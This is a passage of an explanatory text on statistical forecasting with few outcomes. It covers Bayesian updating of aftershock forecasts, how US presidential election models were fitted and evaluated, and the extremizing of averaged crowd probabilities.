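Hold b, c and p at their generic values, and let N₀ be the number of aftershocks the formula would predict for the period if a were zero. The expected number is then N₀ × 10^a. If the network has recorded n aftershocks, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on a is

n·a·ln 10 − N₀·10^a.

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = N₀·10^a. As in the delivery model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the value at which the forecast total equals the observed total. The exact times of the aftershocks drop out, and only their number matters. If N is the number that the generic value of a predicts, the estimate is

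new a = generic a + log₁₀(n/N).

Twice as many aftershocks as predicted raise a by 0.30, and half as many lower it by 0.30.

The standard error follows from the curvature, which at the peak is n × (ln 10)². One over its square root is 1/(2.303 × √n), or

0.434/√n.

After 4 aftershocks the standard error is 0.22, and after 100 it is 0.04.

The Bayesian estimate is approximately the precision-weighted average from the delivery example. With a prior standard deviation s, the weight on the data is

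n/(n + 0.19/s²),

where 0.19 is 0.434 squared. For southern California, s is 0.50 and 0.19/s² is 0.75, so the prior counts for as much as three-quarters of one imaginary aftershock. The published spread is narrower for California's hydrothermal areas, such as the Coso volcanic field, at 0.29. Outside California it has an extra term that can widen it to about 0.75 in a typical subduction zone, where one plate slides under another.

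| Aftershocks recorded | Standard error of a | Weight on data, s = 0.29 | Weight on data, s = 0.50 | Weight on data, s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 31% | 57% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 69% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake strikes southern California and the network records 5 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more in the first four hours, compared with the 10.7 that the generic values predict. The maximum likelihood estimate is −2.30 + log₁₀(5/10.7) = −2.63. The data have 87% of the weight, so the Bayesian estimate is −2.59 and the forecast for the following days falls by about half. The uncertainty about the rate also shrinks, from a factor of nearly ten in either direction to a little over two.

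If no aftershocks arrived in those four hours, the maximum likelihood estimate of a would be minus infinity. With the prior, the most probable value of a would be only 0.86 below the generic value, which would cut the forecast to about a seventh of the generic one.

The generic value was built on dozens of sequences, yet it loses its influence after a single aftershock, while the purchasing manager's guess counted for as much as 26 late orders. The prior is weak because sequences differ so much. Reasenberg and Jones knew the average of a across their 62 sequences to within about 0.07. A forecaster who used that figure as the prior's standard deviation would give the prior as much weight as 38 aftershocks, and would repeat the mistake of using a pooled industry average as the prior for one plant.

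### Why the other parameters stay fixed

Productivity can be estimated from a count alone, but p describes how the rate changes over time, and a short record contains little information about that. In the magnitude 6 example, the generic values predict about 15 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more between the fifteenth minute and the end of the first day. Even if c is known exactly and all 15 are recorded, the standard error of p is about 0.2.

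An error of that size hardly affects the forecast for the next few hours, but it changes the forecast for the next month a great deal. Given the same 15 aftershocks, the formula predicts these numbers for the following 30 days:

| Value of p | Aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more, days 2 to 31 |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 49 |
| 0.83 (generic) | 23 |
| 1.03 | 11 |

Changing p by one standard error therefore changes the month's forecast by a factor of about two, whereas changing a by one standard error (0.11 with 15 aftershocks) changes it by a factor of 1.3.

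For the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, Reasenberg and Jones fitted the model to the first 24 hours of aftershocks and got too high a value of a and too low a value of p. The forecast therefore greatly overestimated the number of aftershocks in the following days. Models fitted to two or more days of data predicted the daily counts well. Reasenberg and Jones had expected trouble on the first day, and had limited the model to four parameters to keep the estimates stable in the early hours, when there are few data.

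Their original procedure averaged each parameter separately with its generic value, which creates a further difficulty. A table for the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, in northern California, gives the results after 153 days:

| Parameter | Generic | Fitted | Combined | Weight on the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.76 | −2.35 | −2.27 | 88% |
| b | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 96% |
| p | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 93% |
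| c | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 5% |

The fitted value of a depends on the fitted value of c, which was 0.51. Keeping a nearly the same but using a much smaller c raises the predicted rate. From day 1 to day 8, the fitted set predicts 0.30 aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more, and the set with the smaller c predicts 0.45. Fitting one parameter while holding the others fixed avoids this problem.

Llenos and Michael (2017), in *Forecasting the (un)productivity of the 2014 M 6.0 South Napa aftershock sequence*, tested the simpler approach on an unusually quiet sequence north of San Francisco. Only 59 aftershocks of magnitude 1.8 or more occurred in the first four and a half days after the mainshock. The 1989 generic values would predict about 680, and the newer values for northern California about 200, although both predictions include small early aftershocks that the network would probably have missed.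 Updating the productivity each day gave better forecasts than keeping the 1989 values.

Llenos and Michael also tested a model fitted to earthquakes around Napa from 1980 until the day before the mainshock. It forecast the sequence more accurately than either of two generic California models. They concluded that starting with local values and quickly updating only productivity may work better than using generic values or updating every parameter. Better starting values still help because the forecast depends on them most in the first hours, when aftershocks are most frequent.

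As an exception, USGS allows an analyst to switch to fitted values of both a and p when a sequence decays unusually fast or slowly. Under the 2021 schedule, the system uses these fitted values without combining them with the generic ones, so the prior no longer has any influence. *New Analyst GUI For Operational Aftershock Forecasting* (Barall, 2026) describes the current software, which still lets analysts fit and adjust parameters by hand.

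### Missing aftershocks in the first hours

All of this assumes that the network records every aftershock above the chosen magnitude. But just after a large earthquake, it misses a large share of the small ones because the ground is still shaking and their signals overlap.

If the network misses half of the aftershocks, the count n is half what it should be, and the estimate of a is too low by 0.30. Collecting more aftershocks doesn't reduce this error while the same share goes missing. With 50 recorded, the standard error is only 0.06, so the estimate looks precise even though it is five standard errors too low.

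Page and colleagues correct for this with a *magnitude of completeness* that changes with time. This is the magnitude above which the network records essentially everything. In Zhu's version of their formula it is

M_c(t) = the larger of m and F·Mₘ − G − H·log₁₀(t),

where m is the network's normal limit. In California m is 3.0, F is 1, G is 4.5 and H is 0.75. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the network is complete above about magnitude 4.2 at ten minutes and 3.6 at one hour, and it returns to 3.0 after seven hours.

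Both n and the expected number then include only aftershocks above M_c(t) at the time they occur. For a magnitude 7.1 mainshock in southern California, the generic values predict 134 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more in the first four hours, of which only 31 are above the limit. If the sequence is exactly average and the network records only those 31, the correction leaves a unchanged. Comparing 31 with 134 would instead lower a by 0.63 and cut the forecast to less than a quarter of its correct value.

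The prior does almost nothing to correct this mistake, because the 31 recorded aftershocks have 98% of the weight. A prior reduces the effect of chance variation in a small count, but not of systematic error in the count.

Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, describes an alternative that keeps the small aftershocks. It multiplies the rate formula by a detection probability, which rises with magnitude and with time since the mainshock, and estimates that probability from the recorded magnitudes. Waiting for a complete record instead could delay the forecast until after the strongest aftershock. Ogata notes that Japanese and American forecasts at the time came out 24 hours or more after the mainshock, while in most sequences the strongest aftershock occurs within the first 24 hours.

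He also explains that a generic value is not an adequate substitute, because similar earthquakes can produce very different numbers of aftershocks. Of two nearby Japanese mainshocks, both of magnitude 6.8, one had six to seven times as many aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more as the other.

### How the forecasts performed

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal errors unrelated to the coefficients. While Reasenberg and Jones were comparing their Northridge models with the actual counts, they found a mistake in the formula that turned rates into probabilities. It had made all their published probabilities since 1989 too low, by up to a factor of about two, even though the parameter estimates were correct.

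The Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019, in eastern California, were the first large test of the current system in the state. *Aftershock forecasts following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California, earthquakes* (Hardebeck, Michael and colleagues, 2019) describes the forecasts. The first came 35 minutes after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake and used the generic values for hydrothermal areas, which predict nearly three times as many first-day aftershocks as those for southern California. Over the next day and a half, updates lowered the productivity estimate slightly and narrowed its uncertainty.

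Then a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck. The forecast in effect at the time gave a 1 in 200 chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the following week, about 50,000 times the usual probability for the place. USGS issued a new generic forecast 47 minutes later and then adapted it to a sequence that was less productive and decayed faster.

*Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes* (Hardebeck, Michael and Page, 2020) compared the actual number of aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more with each forecast's 95% range. The number fell within the range after the first earthquake, until the second one struck. After the magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, especially for periods as long as a month. The best-fitting value of p was also still changing after four months. Hardebeck and her co-authors suspect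 that a smooth decay is too simple for a sequence in which large aftershocks set off bursts of their own.

Nepal had a similar surprise in 2015. *International Aftershock Forecasting* (Michael, Blanpied and colleagues, 2015) reports that the magnitude 7.3 aftershock of the Gorkha earthquake also had an estimated chance of 1 in 200 in the week it happened. These two cases don't show that the forecasts were too low. Both are well known because the unlikely event occurred, and a fair test would also count the weeks with similar forecasts in which no such aftershock occurred.

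Simulated sequences avoid this selection problem and let researchers compare updated and generic forecasts on the same data. In *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, Schneider, Barall and colleagues simulated ten aftershock sequences each for mainshocks of magnitude 6, 7 and 8. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from a yes/no event to a distribution of possible counts.

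Forecasts with Bayesian updating were more accurate and had narrower ranges than forecasts with fixed generic values. They also underpredicted more, meaning that the actual number of aftershocks exceeded the top of the range by more. This follows from narrowing the range, because the generic range is wide enough to include almost any burst of aftershocks. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user. Schneider and colleagues point out that search and rescue teams may care most about avoiding underprediction, while engineers waiting to inspect buildings may prefer forecasts that don't overpredict.

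The simulations used standard parameter values and a complete record of aftershocks. They therefore left out two conditions that matter in practice: sequences far from average, where updating should help more, and missing early data, where updating can do harm.

Longer forecasts do less well on real sequences. Zhu rebuilt the USGS model and applied it to 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025, updating a with the aftershocks from the first 1.6 hours. The median ratio of predicted to observed aftershocks was 0.93 for the first three hours, 0.87 for the first week and 0.63 for the first month. The three-hour figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because that period includes the 1.6 hours used for the update. The shortfall at one month may be partly due to ordinary background earthquakes, which the formula leaves out.

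Zhu compared this model, which updates only one parameter, with QuakeGen, a neural network trained on 2,046 earlier sequences to generate maps of future aftershocks. QuakeGen was much better at predicting where aftershocks would occur. On their overall rate, the two scored almost the same over the first 12 hours (3.71 for QuakeGen and 3.70 for the simpler model). QuakeGen did better only over longer periods, scoring 0.99 against 0.53 for a month.

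### When every earthquake can trigger others

The Reasenberg-Jones formula attributes all aftershocks to the mainshock. USGS acknowledges that this works poorly when a large aftershock triggers many aftershocks of its own, and in *swarms*, which are groups of earthquakes of similar size without a clear mainshock. Aftershocks triggered by a large aftershock also distort the fit. When Reasenberg fitted the Loma Prieta sequence, a magnitude 5.7 aftershock in April 1990 had added so many late events that the decay looked slower than it was. He got a higher p after excluding them.

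The *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model, which Ogata introduced in the 1980s, lets every earthquake trigger others. The rate at time t is

rate = μ + Σ K·e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p,

where the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with times tᵢ and magnitudes Mᵢ. The parameter μ is the rate of background earthquakes that nothing in the record triggered. K is the productivity of an earthquake of the reference magnitude M₀, and α sets how fast productivity grows with magnitude. The parameters c and p have the same roles as before, but apply to the aftershocks of each earthquake separately. After a large aftershock, the forecast rises at once, without waiting for a new estimate of the productivity.

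The log-likelihood has the same form as before, but the simple estimate from a count no longer works because nobody knows which earthquake triggered which. Different parameter combinations can fit the same record almost equally well. Many earthquakes in one hour might mean that small earthquakes trigger many others (a high K) or that large ones are especially productive (a high α), and a steady low rate might come from background earthquakes or from slowly decaying aftershocks.

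Ross (2021) explains in *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences* that the model's likelihood is nearly flat around its highest point and can have several peaks, and that errors in one parameter are correlated with errors in others. Maximum likelihood estimates can therefore be far from the true values, and treating them as exact makes forecasts look more certain than they are.

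Schneider and Guttorp (2023), in *Characterizing Aftershock Dynamics in the Pacific Northwest Using Bayesian Etas*, found that their maximum likelihood estimates depended on the optimization program and its starting values. Unlike in the logistic model, a hand-set starting value can therefore influence the result even when the forecaster wants to rely only on the data, and the output doesn't show how strongly.

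A prior makes the influence explicit. Schneider and Guttorp found that Bayesian estimates did not depend on such choices and fitted their records better than maximum likelihood estimates. Computing the Bayesian estimates used to be slow because calculating the likelihood involves comparing every earthquake with every earlier one.

Ross sped up the calculation by treating the unknown parent of each earthquake as another quantity to estimate. Once the computer has guessed the parents, the background rate depends only on the earthquakes without one, and the other parameters separate into small groups that it can estimate almost independently. It then uses the new parameters to guess the parents again, and repeats. For a catalogue of 5,000 earthquakes, this cut the time needed to estimate the background rate from nearly 40 hours to about 11 minutes.

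USGS has gradually adopted the ETAS model, which it used for Nepal after the magnitude 7.3 aftershock in 2015. An older version of its public guide states that forecasts use only the Reasenberg-Jones model, while the current guide lists both models.

Hardebeck and Schneider (2025), in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, describe a prototype that also starts with generic distributions of the ETAS parameters for the region and updates them as aftershocks arrive. The prototype allows for aftershocks that the network misses. Schneider and colleagues simulated sequences in which the mainshock and its aftershocks had separate productivities. Forecasts that used a single productivity for both were only slightly less accurate.

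Estimating the generic distributions requires past sequences, and some regions have few. The Pacific Northwest has a high earthquake hazard but a small and complicated record. *What do we know without the catalog* (2024) describes asking experts what aftershock patterns they would expect there and turning their answers into priors for the ETAS parameters.

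## US presidential election forecasts: twenty outcomes since 1948

A forecaster of US presidential elections gets one new outcome every four years, whereas a seismologist can correct an aftershock forecast the same afternoon. The country held only twenty presidential elections from 1948 through 2024, and the forecaster has to choose, fit and test a model on those outcomes.

### A vote share from the economy and incumbency

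The oldest models use *fundamentals*, meaning conditions such as economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether the president is running again. The economist Ray Fair's equation, first applied to the 1980 election, uses no polls. According to PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation*, the equation assumes that incumbents have an advantage, voters want change after two terms, there is a slight bias towards the Republicans, and the economy affects the incumbent party's vote.

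A model of this kind might read

v = a + b₁·growth + b₂·incumbent + b₃·third term + error

where v is the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote. The last two predictors equal 1 if the president is running and if the party is seeking a third term in a row. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped with the same spread, the maximum likelihood estimates are the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors smallest.

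The vote share in each election provides more information for estimating a model than the winner does. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that landslides such as 1984 are easy to call and near-ties such as 2000 come down to chance, so a list of winners provides very little information.

Even so, four coefficients are a lot to estimate from twenty elections. Suppose the true scatter around the equation has a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimated coefficients partly fit that scatter, so the model's typical error is about 2.7 points on the twenty elections and about 3.4 on a new one. If the model predicts 52% for the incumbent party, a forecaster who uses 2.7 gives it a 77% chance of winning the popular vote, when the correct figure is about 72%.

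In *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, Lauderdale and Linzer (2015) argue that most published models overstate how much we can learn from past elections. The models generally overlook the uncertainty in the coefficients, the choice of specification, and the step from the popular vote to the Electoral College, where most states give all their votes to one candidate. That last step can matter most. In a simplified calculation for 2020, Gelman and his co-authors assumed that Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win. With that handicap, a party forecast to win 52% would have a 54% chance of winning the presidency, compared with 72% without it.

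### Searching for predictors

A forecaster rarely starts with just three predictors. The forecasting site 538, formerly FiveThirtyEight, used 11 economic indicators in 2024. Choosing three of the 11 gives 165 possible models. If the forecaster can also measure each indicator over the last quarter, the last year, the last two years or the whole term, there are 10,560 possible models.

Suppose someone tries 40 predictors that are unrelated to elections and independent of one another, then keeps the one that fits best. Over twenty elections, that predictor will typically explain about 28% of the variance in the vote, and 87% of the time at least one of the forty will pass the usual 5% significance test. Compared with a model with no predictors, the resulting model's errors are about 15% smaller on the old elections but about 12% larger on new ones. Counting events or elections per coefficient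 doesn't reveal this problem, because the final model has only an intercept and a slope, and the count leaves out the 39 discarded predictors.

Rules that only pick a winner are even easier to overfit. The historian Allan Lichtman's "13 keys", a set of true/false questions, picked most winners from 1984 to 2020 but missed in 2024. Dalvi's *Predicting Every Election Since 1916* gives a simpler rule with a perfect record to show how little such a record means. A rule unrelated to politics has a 1 in 268 million chance of matching all 28 winners from 1916 to 2024, but a computer can try hundreds of millions of rules.

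Forecasters also revise their models from one election to the next. Fair has changed his equation several times. The Center for Politics (2020) published a model based on evaluations of the president, arguing that polarisation and the pandemic had made the economy and incumbency less useful as predictors. The model gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of re-election. The argument was reasonable, but the data included no earlier pandemic election to test it on.

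Forecasters limit overfitting in several ways. *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting* (Morris, 2020) describes how The Economist's 2020 model combined eight economic variables into one index. In 2024, 538 did the same with eleven variables and kept each one's weight between 5% and 15%. Equal weights would be about 9% each, so 538 stayed fairly close to equal weighting, which did well on the Illinois grades. It also shrank its regression coefficients towards zero and left out one plausible variable for fear of overfitting. However, 538 still fitted part of the index to past results, choosing the rate at which older economic news fades by seeing which rate best predicted elections since 1952.

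538 expected predictions from these fundamentals to miss the margin in an average state by about 6.5 points. A candidate with a predicted lead of 3 points in a state would then lose it 32% of the time.

A forecaster can also use older elections. *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (Silver, 2024) describes a regression on elections since 1880 that gives more weight to recent ones. This nearly doubles the sample, but it assumes that voters in the 1880s responded to the economy somewhat as voters do now.

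More election data would not have solved the main forecasting problem of 2024. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (2024), the political scientists contributing to a journal issue had estimated their models with an incumbent running. Biden withdrew four days after the manuscript deadline. The forecasters then had to decide how much of an incumbent's advantage to give his vice-president, Kamala Harris.

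### What the modellers set by judgement

Newer models treat the fundamentals as a prior and the polls as data, and weight each by its precision. Merlin Heidemanns, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the journalist G. Elliott Morris built The Economist's 2020 model. Its main rival was FiveThirtyEight, then run by Nate Silver. By 2024 Morris had moved to 538 and built a new model there, and Silver was publishing his old model independently.

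A forecast must allow for errors that all the polls share, because averaging more polls cannot remove them. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, started with a 3% error for each poll, based on past elections, and then checked whether the forecasts looked reasonable. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, Biden's expected share is 54% and he needs 51.7%. Raising the standard deviation of that share from 2 points to 3 lowers his chance of winning from 87.5% to 77%.

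Twenty elections are too few to determine the standard deviation precisely. If a forecaster estimates it at 2 from those elections, the 95% range runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, so the win probability could be anywhere from 79% to 93%.

Forecasters also have to allow for voters changing their minds, and *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) names these two allowances as a key difference between forecasts. The polls moved about 3 points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and about 9 points in 1976. On the morning of the 2016 election, published estimates of Hillary Clinton's chances ranged from 72% at FiveThirtyEight to 99% at the Princeton Election Consortium, with two others at 91% and 98%. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists all four. Clinton lost, so the log loss was 1.27 for FiveThirtyEight and 4.61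 for the Princeton Election Consortium.

Correlations between states are even harder to estimate. Heidemanns and colleagues calculated them from past results and from traits such as education, set the negative ones to zero, and added a constant to all of them. They adjusted the details until the state and national swings looked reasonable.

Silver's 2020 model used lower correlations between states. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), Gelman calculated them from the site's 40,000 published simulations. The correlation was 0.81 for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, 0.43 for Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and −0.42 for Washington and Mississippi. If Trump won New Jersey, which was very unlikely under the model, his chance of winning Alaska fell from 80% to 58%. Gelman argued that it should rise, because a win in New Jersey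 would almost certainly mean that the polls were wrong everywhere or that opinion had moved nationally.

He suspected that the low correlations had also made the state forecasts too wide. Nearly independent errors cancel out across the country. For fifty equal states to produce a national standard deviation of 3 points, each state needs a standard deviation of about 3.3 points if the average correlation is 0.8, and 4.7 if it is 0.4.

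Silver replied that his correlations came from detailed data, that the critics had misread his method, and that the points they raised were "more debatable than wrong". Gelman's argument about New Jersey and Alaska is stronger, since Silver didn't explain why a Trump landslide would miss Alaska. But Gelman later conceded, in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), that the faults were in the tails and did not directly affect the headline probabilities.

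In the summer of 2020 the Economist's model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Silver, in turn, was among the critics who thought this was too high. The modellers agreed, found bugs, raised the correlations between states and got a new estimate of 98%.

The third setting is the *width of the tails*, meaning how likely very large errors are. The Economist's model used normal errors. A t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has a similar shape near the centre but makes large errors much more likely. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, the modellers explain that they tried both when Biden's chance was around 85%, saw little difference and kept the normal because it was simpler. By the autumn, a tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from their forecast. At that distance, the normal gives the leader a 99.9% chance of winning the popular vote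 and the t distribution gives 98.0%, and the modellers wished they had chosen the t. Under that t distribution, an error of three units or more in either direction has a 4% chance, so there is a 44% chance that twenty elections would include no such error. The absence of one is therefore only weak evidence against the t distribution.

538's 2024 model used a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and took that number and the size of the polling error from a separate model of past polling misses. The model's problem was the weight it gave the fundamentals. FlowingData's *Nate Silver critiques the new 538 forecast model* (2024) quotes Silver complaining in July that Biden had gained ground in the forecast while the polling average moved 2 points towards Trump.

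Morris replied in August, after Biden had withdrawn, using the example of Pennsylvania on 21 July (538, 2024). Trump led there by 3.9 points in the polls, while the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 1. Weighted by precision, the polls should have received 74% of the weight, which would have put Trump ahead by 2.6. The model instead had him ahead by 0.3, as if the polls had received only about 27%. Morris blamed the way the model simulated correlated movement in all the states at once, which had pulled the forecast towards the fundamentals more than he intended. The replacement model ran the polling and fundamentals forecasts separately and averaged them, giving the polls 81% of the weight in late August and 98.5% on election day.

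Back-tests on earlier elections had not revealed the fault. Gelman (2016) had written eight years earlier that a forecaster who adjusts by judgement is open to bias and bad incentives, while one who sticks to a preset algorithm may have to watch as the estimate "goes off the cliff".

### Fifty states, about two outcomes

Each election produces fifty state results, which looks like a way out of the shortage. But the polls tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once. Suppose each of N state errors has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

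σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For independent errors it would be σ²/N. So N correlated results pin down the average error as well as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For fifty states with a correlation of 0.5, that is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.5) = 1.96, or about two. At 0.8, the average correlation in 538's first 2024 model, it is 1.2. Three thousand counties at 0.5 would still amount to only two, and counties would probably be more strongly correlated than states.

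If the likelihood multiplies the fifty state results together as if they were independent, it counts each election as fifty outcomes. Economic growth is a national predictor, with the same value in every state. If a forecaster fits its coefficient to 18 elections and 50 states, the program treats the data as 900 independent cases and reports a standard error that is too small by a factor of √25.5, or about 5. The 95% interval then contains the true value only about 30% of the time.

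Correlation between states also makes model choice less reliable. A forecaster who adds a coefficient whenever it lowers the total log loss by more than 1 will accept a useless predictor about 16% of the time when the cases are independent, but about 78% of the time with these correlated states. 538 guarded against this by giving each election year its own term for effects shared by the whole country.

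The shared error matters less when comparing states, since it cancels when we subtract one state's result from another's. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* describes a back-test of the Economist's model on the 150 state results of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Nearly 10% of the results fell outside the 95% intervals, and a few missed by 3 or 4 standard deviations. The misses went in both directions, so the modellers concluded that having only three elections did not excuse them. Switching to a t distribution improved the coverage slightly.

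In *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman judged that the Economist's 2020 forecast had been overconfident. FiveThirtyEight's more empirical method had other problems but not that bias.

### How long it takes to verify a forecaster

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how many elections it would take to show that a forecaster is better than a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that elections are independent, and that the pundit knows nothing, all of which reduce the number of elections needed. They calculated when the forecaster would have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

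| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which is 75%.

Telling good forecasters apart takes longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined a candidate who truly wins 89% of the time and a forecaster who always says 89%. By the Brier score, this perfect forecaster would need 28 years to be reliably ahead of a rival who always says 50%, 204 years for one who says 75%, and 2,588 years for one who says 85%. They mistakenly report the same times for absolute error. By their own formula, the perfect forecaster would be reliably ahead of all three rivals on absolute error after three elections, but a forecaster who always says 100% would rank higher still.

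Using state results reduces the time needed to tell two forecasting models apart, but it can still take decades. The researchers treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated thousands of years of elections from it, including its correlations between states. Distinguishing the true model from the Economist's took 21 elections, or 84 years, using the Brier score on state winners, and more than 4,000 years using absolute error in electoral votes.

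They also compared actual errors in the vote share from 2008 to 2020. The average fundamentals forecast missed by 1.0 point and the poll-based forecasts by 0.9. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in the first two elections and the fundamentals forecasts in the last two.

Gelman objected in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that judging forecasts only by whether they picked the winner discards most of the evidence, because forecasters predict vote margins. Nobody who had looked at the data would have treated 1984 or 1996 as a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time would not, on average, beat a coin flip until 2028, and that beating a better-informed pundit would take longer.

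A calculation supports each side on a different question. Suppose vote shares are normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5. That forecaster picks the winner 83% of the time and needs about 13 elections to be reliably ahead of a coin flip in winners picked, or 6 to be reliably ahead of someone who always predicts 50% in squared error on the vote share. But it takes 27 elections, or 108 years, to be reliably ahead of a rival who adds some noise to the same forecasts, raising the standard deviation of the errors from 2.5 points to 3. Gelman agrees that accuracy alone can't decide between reasonable forecasts.

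Morris suggested comparing forecasts with each state's previous result, which is harder to beat than a coin flip and takes the vote share into account. The economist Rajiv Sethi pointed to a test in which an imaginary trader bets on a prediction market using a model's probabilities. He expected a coin-flipper to lose heavily. The trader's profits still depend on the same few elections, although price changes during the campaign add some information.

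Berry (2024) argues in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts which have survived many elections are likely to be informative. Survival is weaker evidence when many forecasters started out, because some can survive by chance, just as the best of forty useless predictors can look good.

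### What the 2024 result added

Silver's final forecast for 2024 was 50-50, and the polling average at Real Clear Politics had the popular vote tied at 48.5% each. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends such a forecast as a real estimate, like a bookmaker's even odds on two well-matched teams. A 50% forecast has a log loss of 0.69 whoever wins, so the winner's identity can't help to judge it. A forecaster who had given Trump 55% would have had a log loss less than 0.1 lower, so Trump's victory is almost no evidence about which of the serious forecasters was better.

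The state results were more informative. Trump won all seven closely contested states, and Nate Silver later described the result as a normal-sized polling error, correlated between states, of the kind his model allowed for. If each of the seven had been an even contest with independent errors, the chance of one candidate winning them all would have been 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance is 25%, and with 0.8 it is about 52%. The sweep is strong evidence against independent errors, which no serious modeller assumed, but it favours a correlation of 0.8 over 0.5 by only about two to one.

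## Crowd and AI forecasts: one coefficient that makes probabilities more extreme

Forecasting tournaments produce outcomes much faster than presidential elections. Hundreds or thousands of people give probabilities for questions such as whether a prime minister will leave office before January, and dozens of those questions are resolved within a year or two. Organisers usually average these probabilities to get one forecast per question. The averages tend to be too close to 50%, so events that the crowd puts at 70% may happen 80% of the time.

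The standard correction multiplies the log-odds of the average forecast by a single coefficient, d. Because only one number needs fitting, a few hundred outcomes are enough to estimate it fairly well. It is harder to know whether a value fitted on one set of questions will work for the next set.

### Why averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, first point out that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so forecasts near either end have more room to err toward the middle. If the evidence supports 90%, and half the forecasters are 1.5 too high on the log-odds scale while the other half are 1.5 too low, they give 98% and 67%, which average 82%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 90%. Using the median forecast also mostly avoids the problem.

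Their other reason is that careful forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads at 2/3. If two experts each see a different toss and both tosses land heads, their average is still 2/3, but two heads justify 3/4. Ten experts with ten heads would also average 2/3, when the ten heads together justify 11/12.

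Each expert in this example is right, given what that expert saw. But if all ten had watched the same toss, 2/3 would also be the correct answer for the group. The right correction therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

Baron and colleagues tested the correction on 80 yes/no questions from a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They split the answers to each question by how expert the forecasters said they were, then found the d that gave the lowest Brier score for each group.

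| Self-rated expertise | Forecasts combined by | Best d | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needs more correction than the median because it is also affected by the lopsided errors, and the less expert group needs more because its members are missing more information. After correction, the less expert group's mean scored better than the experts' mean, though Baron and colleagues tested d on the same questions they used to fit it.

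The individual values of d are less certain than the published error estimates of 0.03 to 0.09 suggest. Those estimates measure how much d varies when one question is left out at a time. Converting them to standard errors usually means multiplying by about nine, which gives 0.3 to 0.8. Baron and colleagues also found best values of d below 1 in other data, presumably because those forecasts were already much too extreme.

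### Multiplying the log-odds

Let h be the crowd's log-odds for a question. The corrected probability p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = d·h.

This is recalibration with a common multiplier and no intercept. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying by d = 1.73 gives 1.47, a probability of 81%. Similarly, 55% becomes 59%, 90% becomes 98%, and 30% becomes 19%. A forecast of 50% does not change.

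Leaving out the intercept makes sense when the wording of a question is arbitrary. "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" should get equal and opposite corrections, but an intercept would push both probabilities in the same direction.

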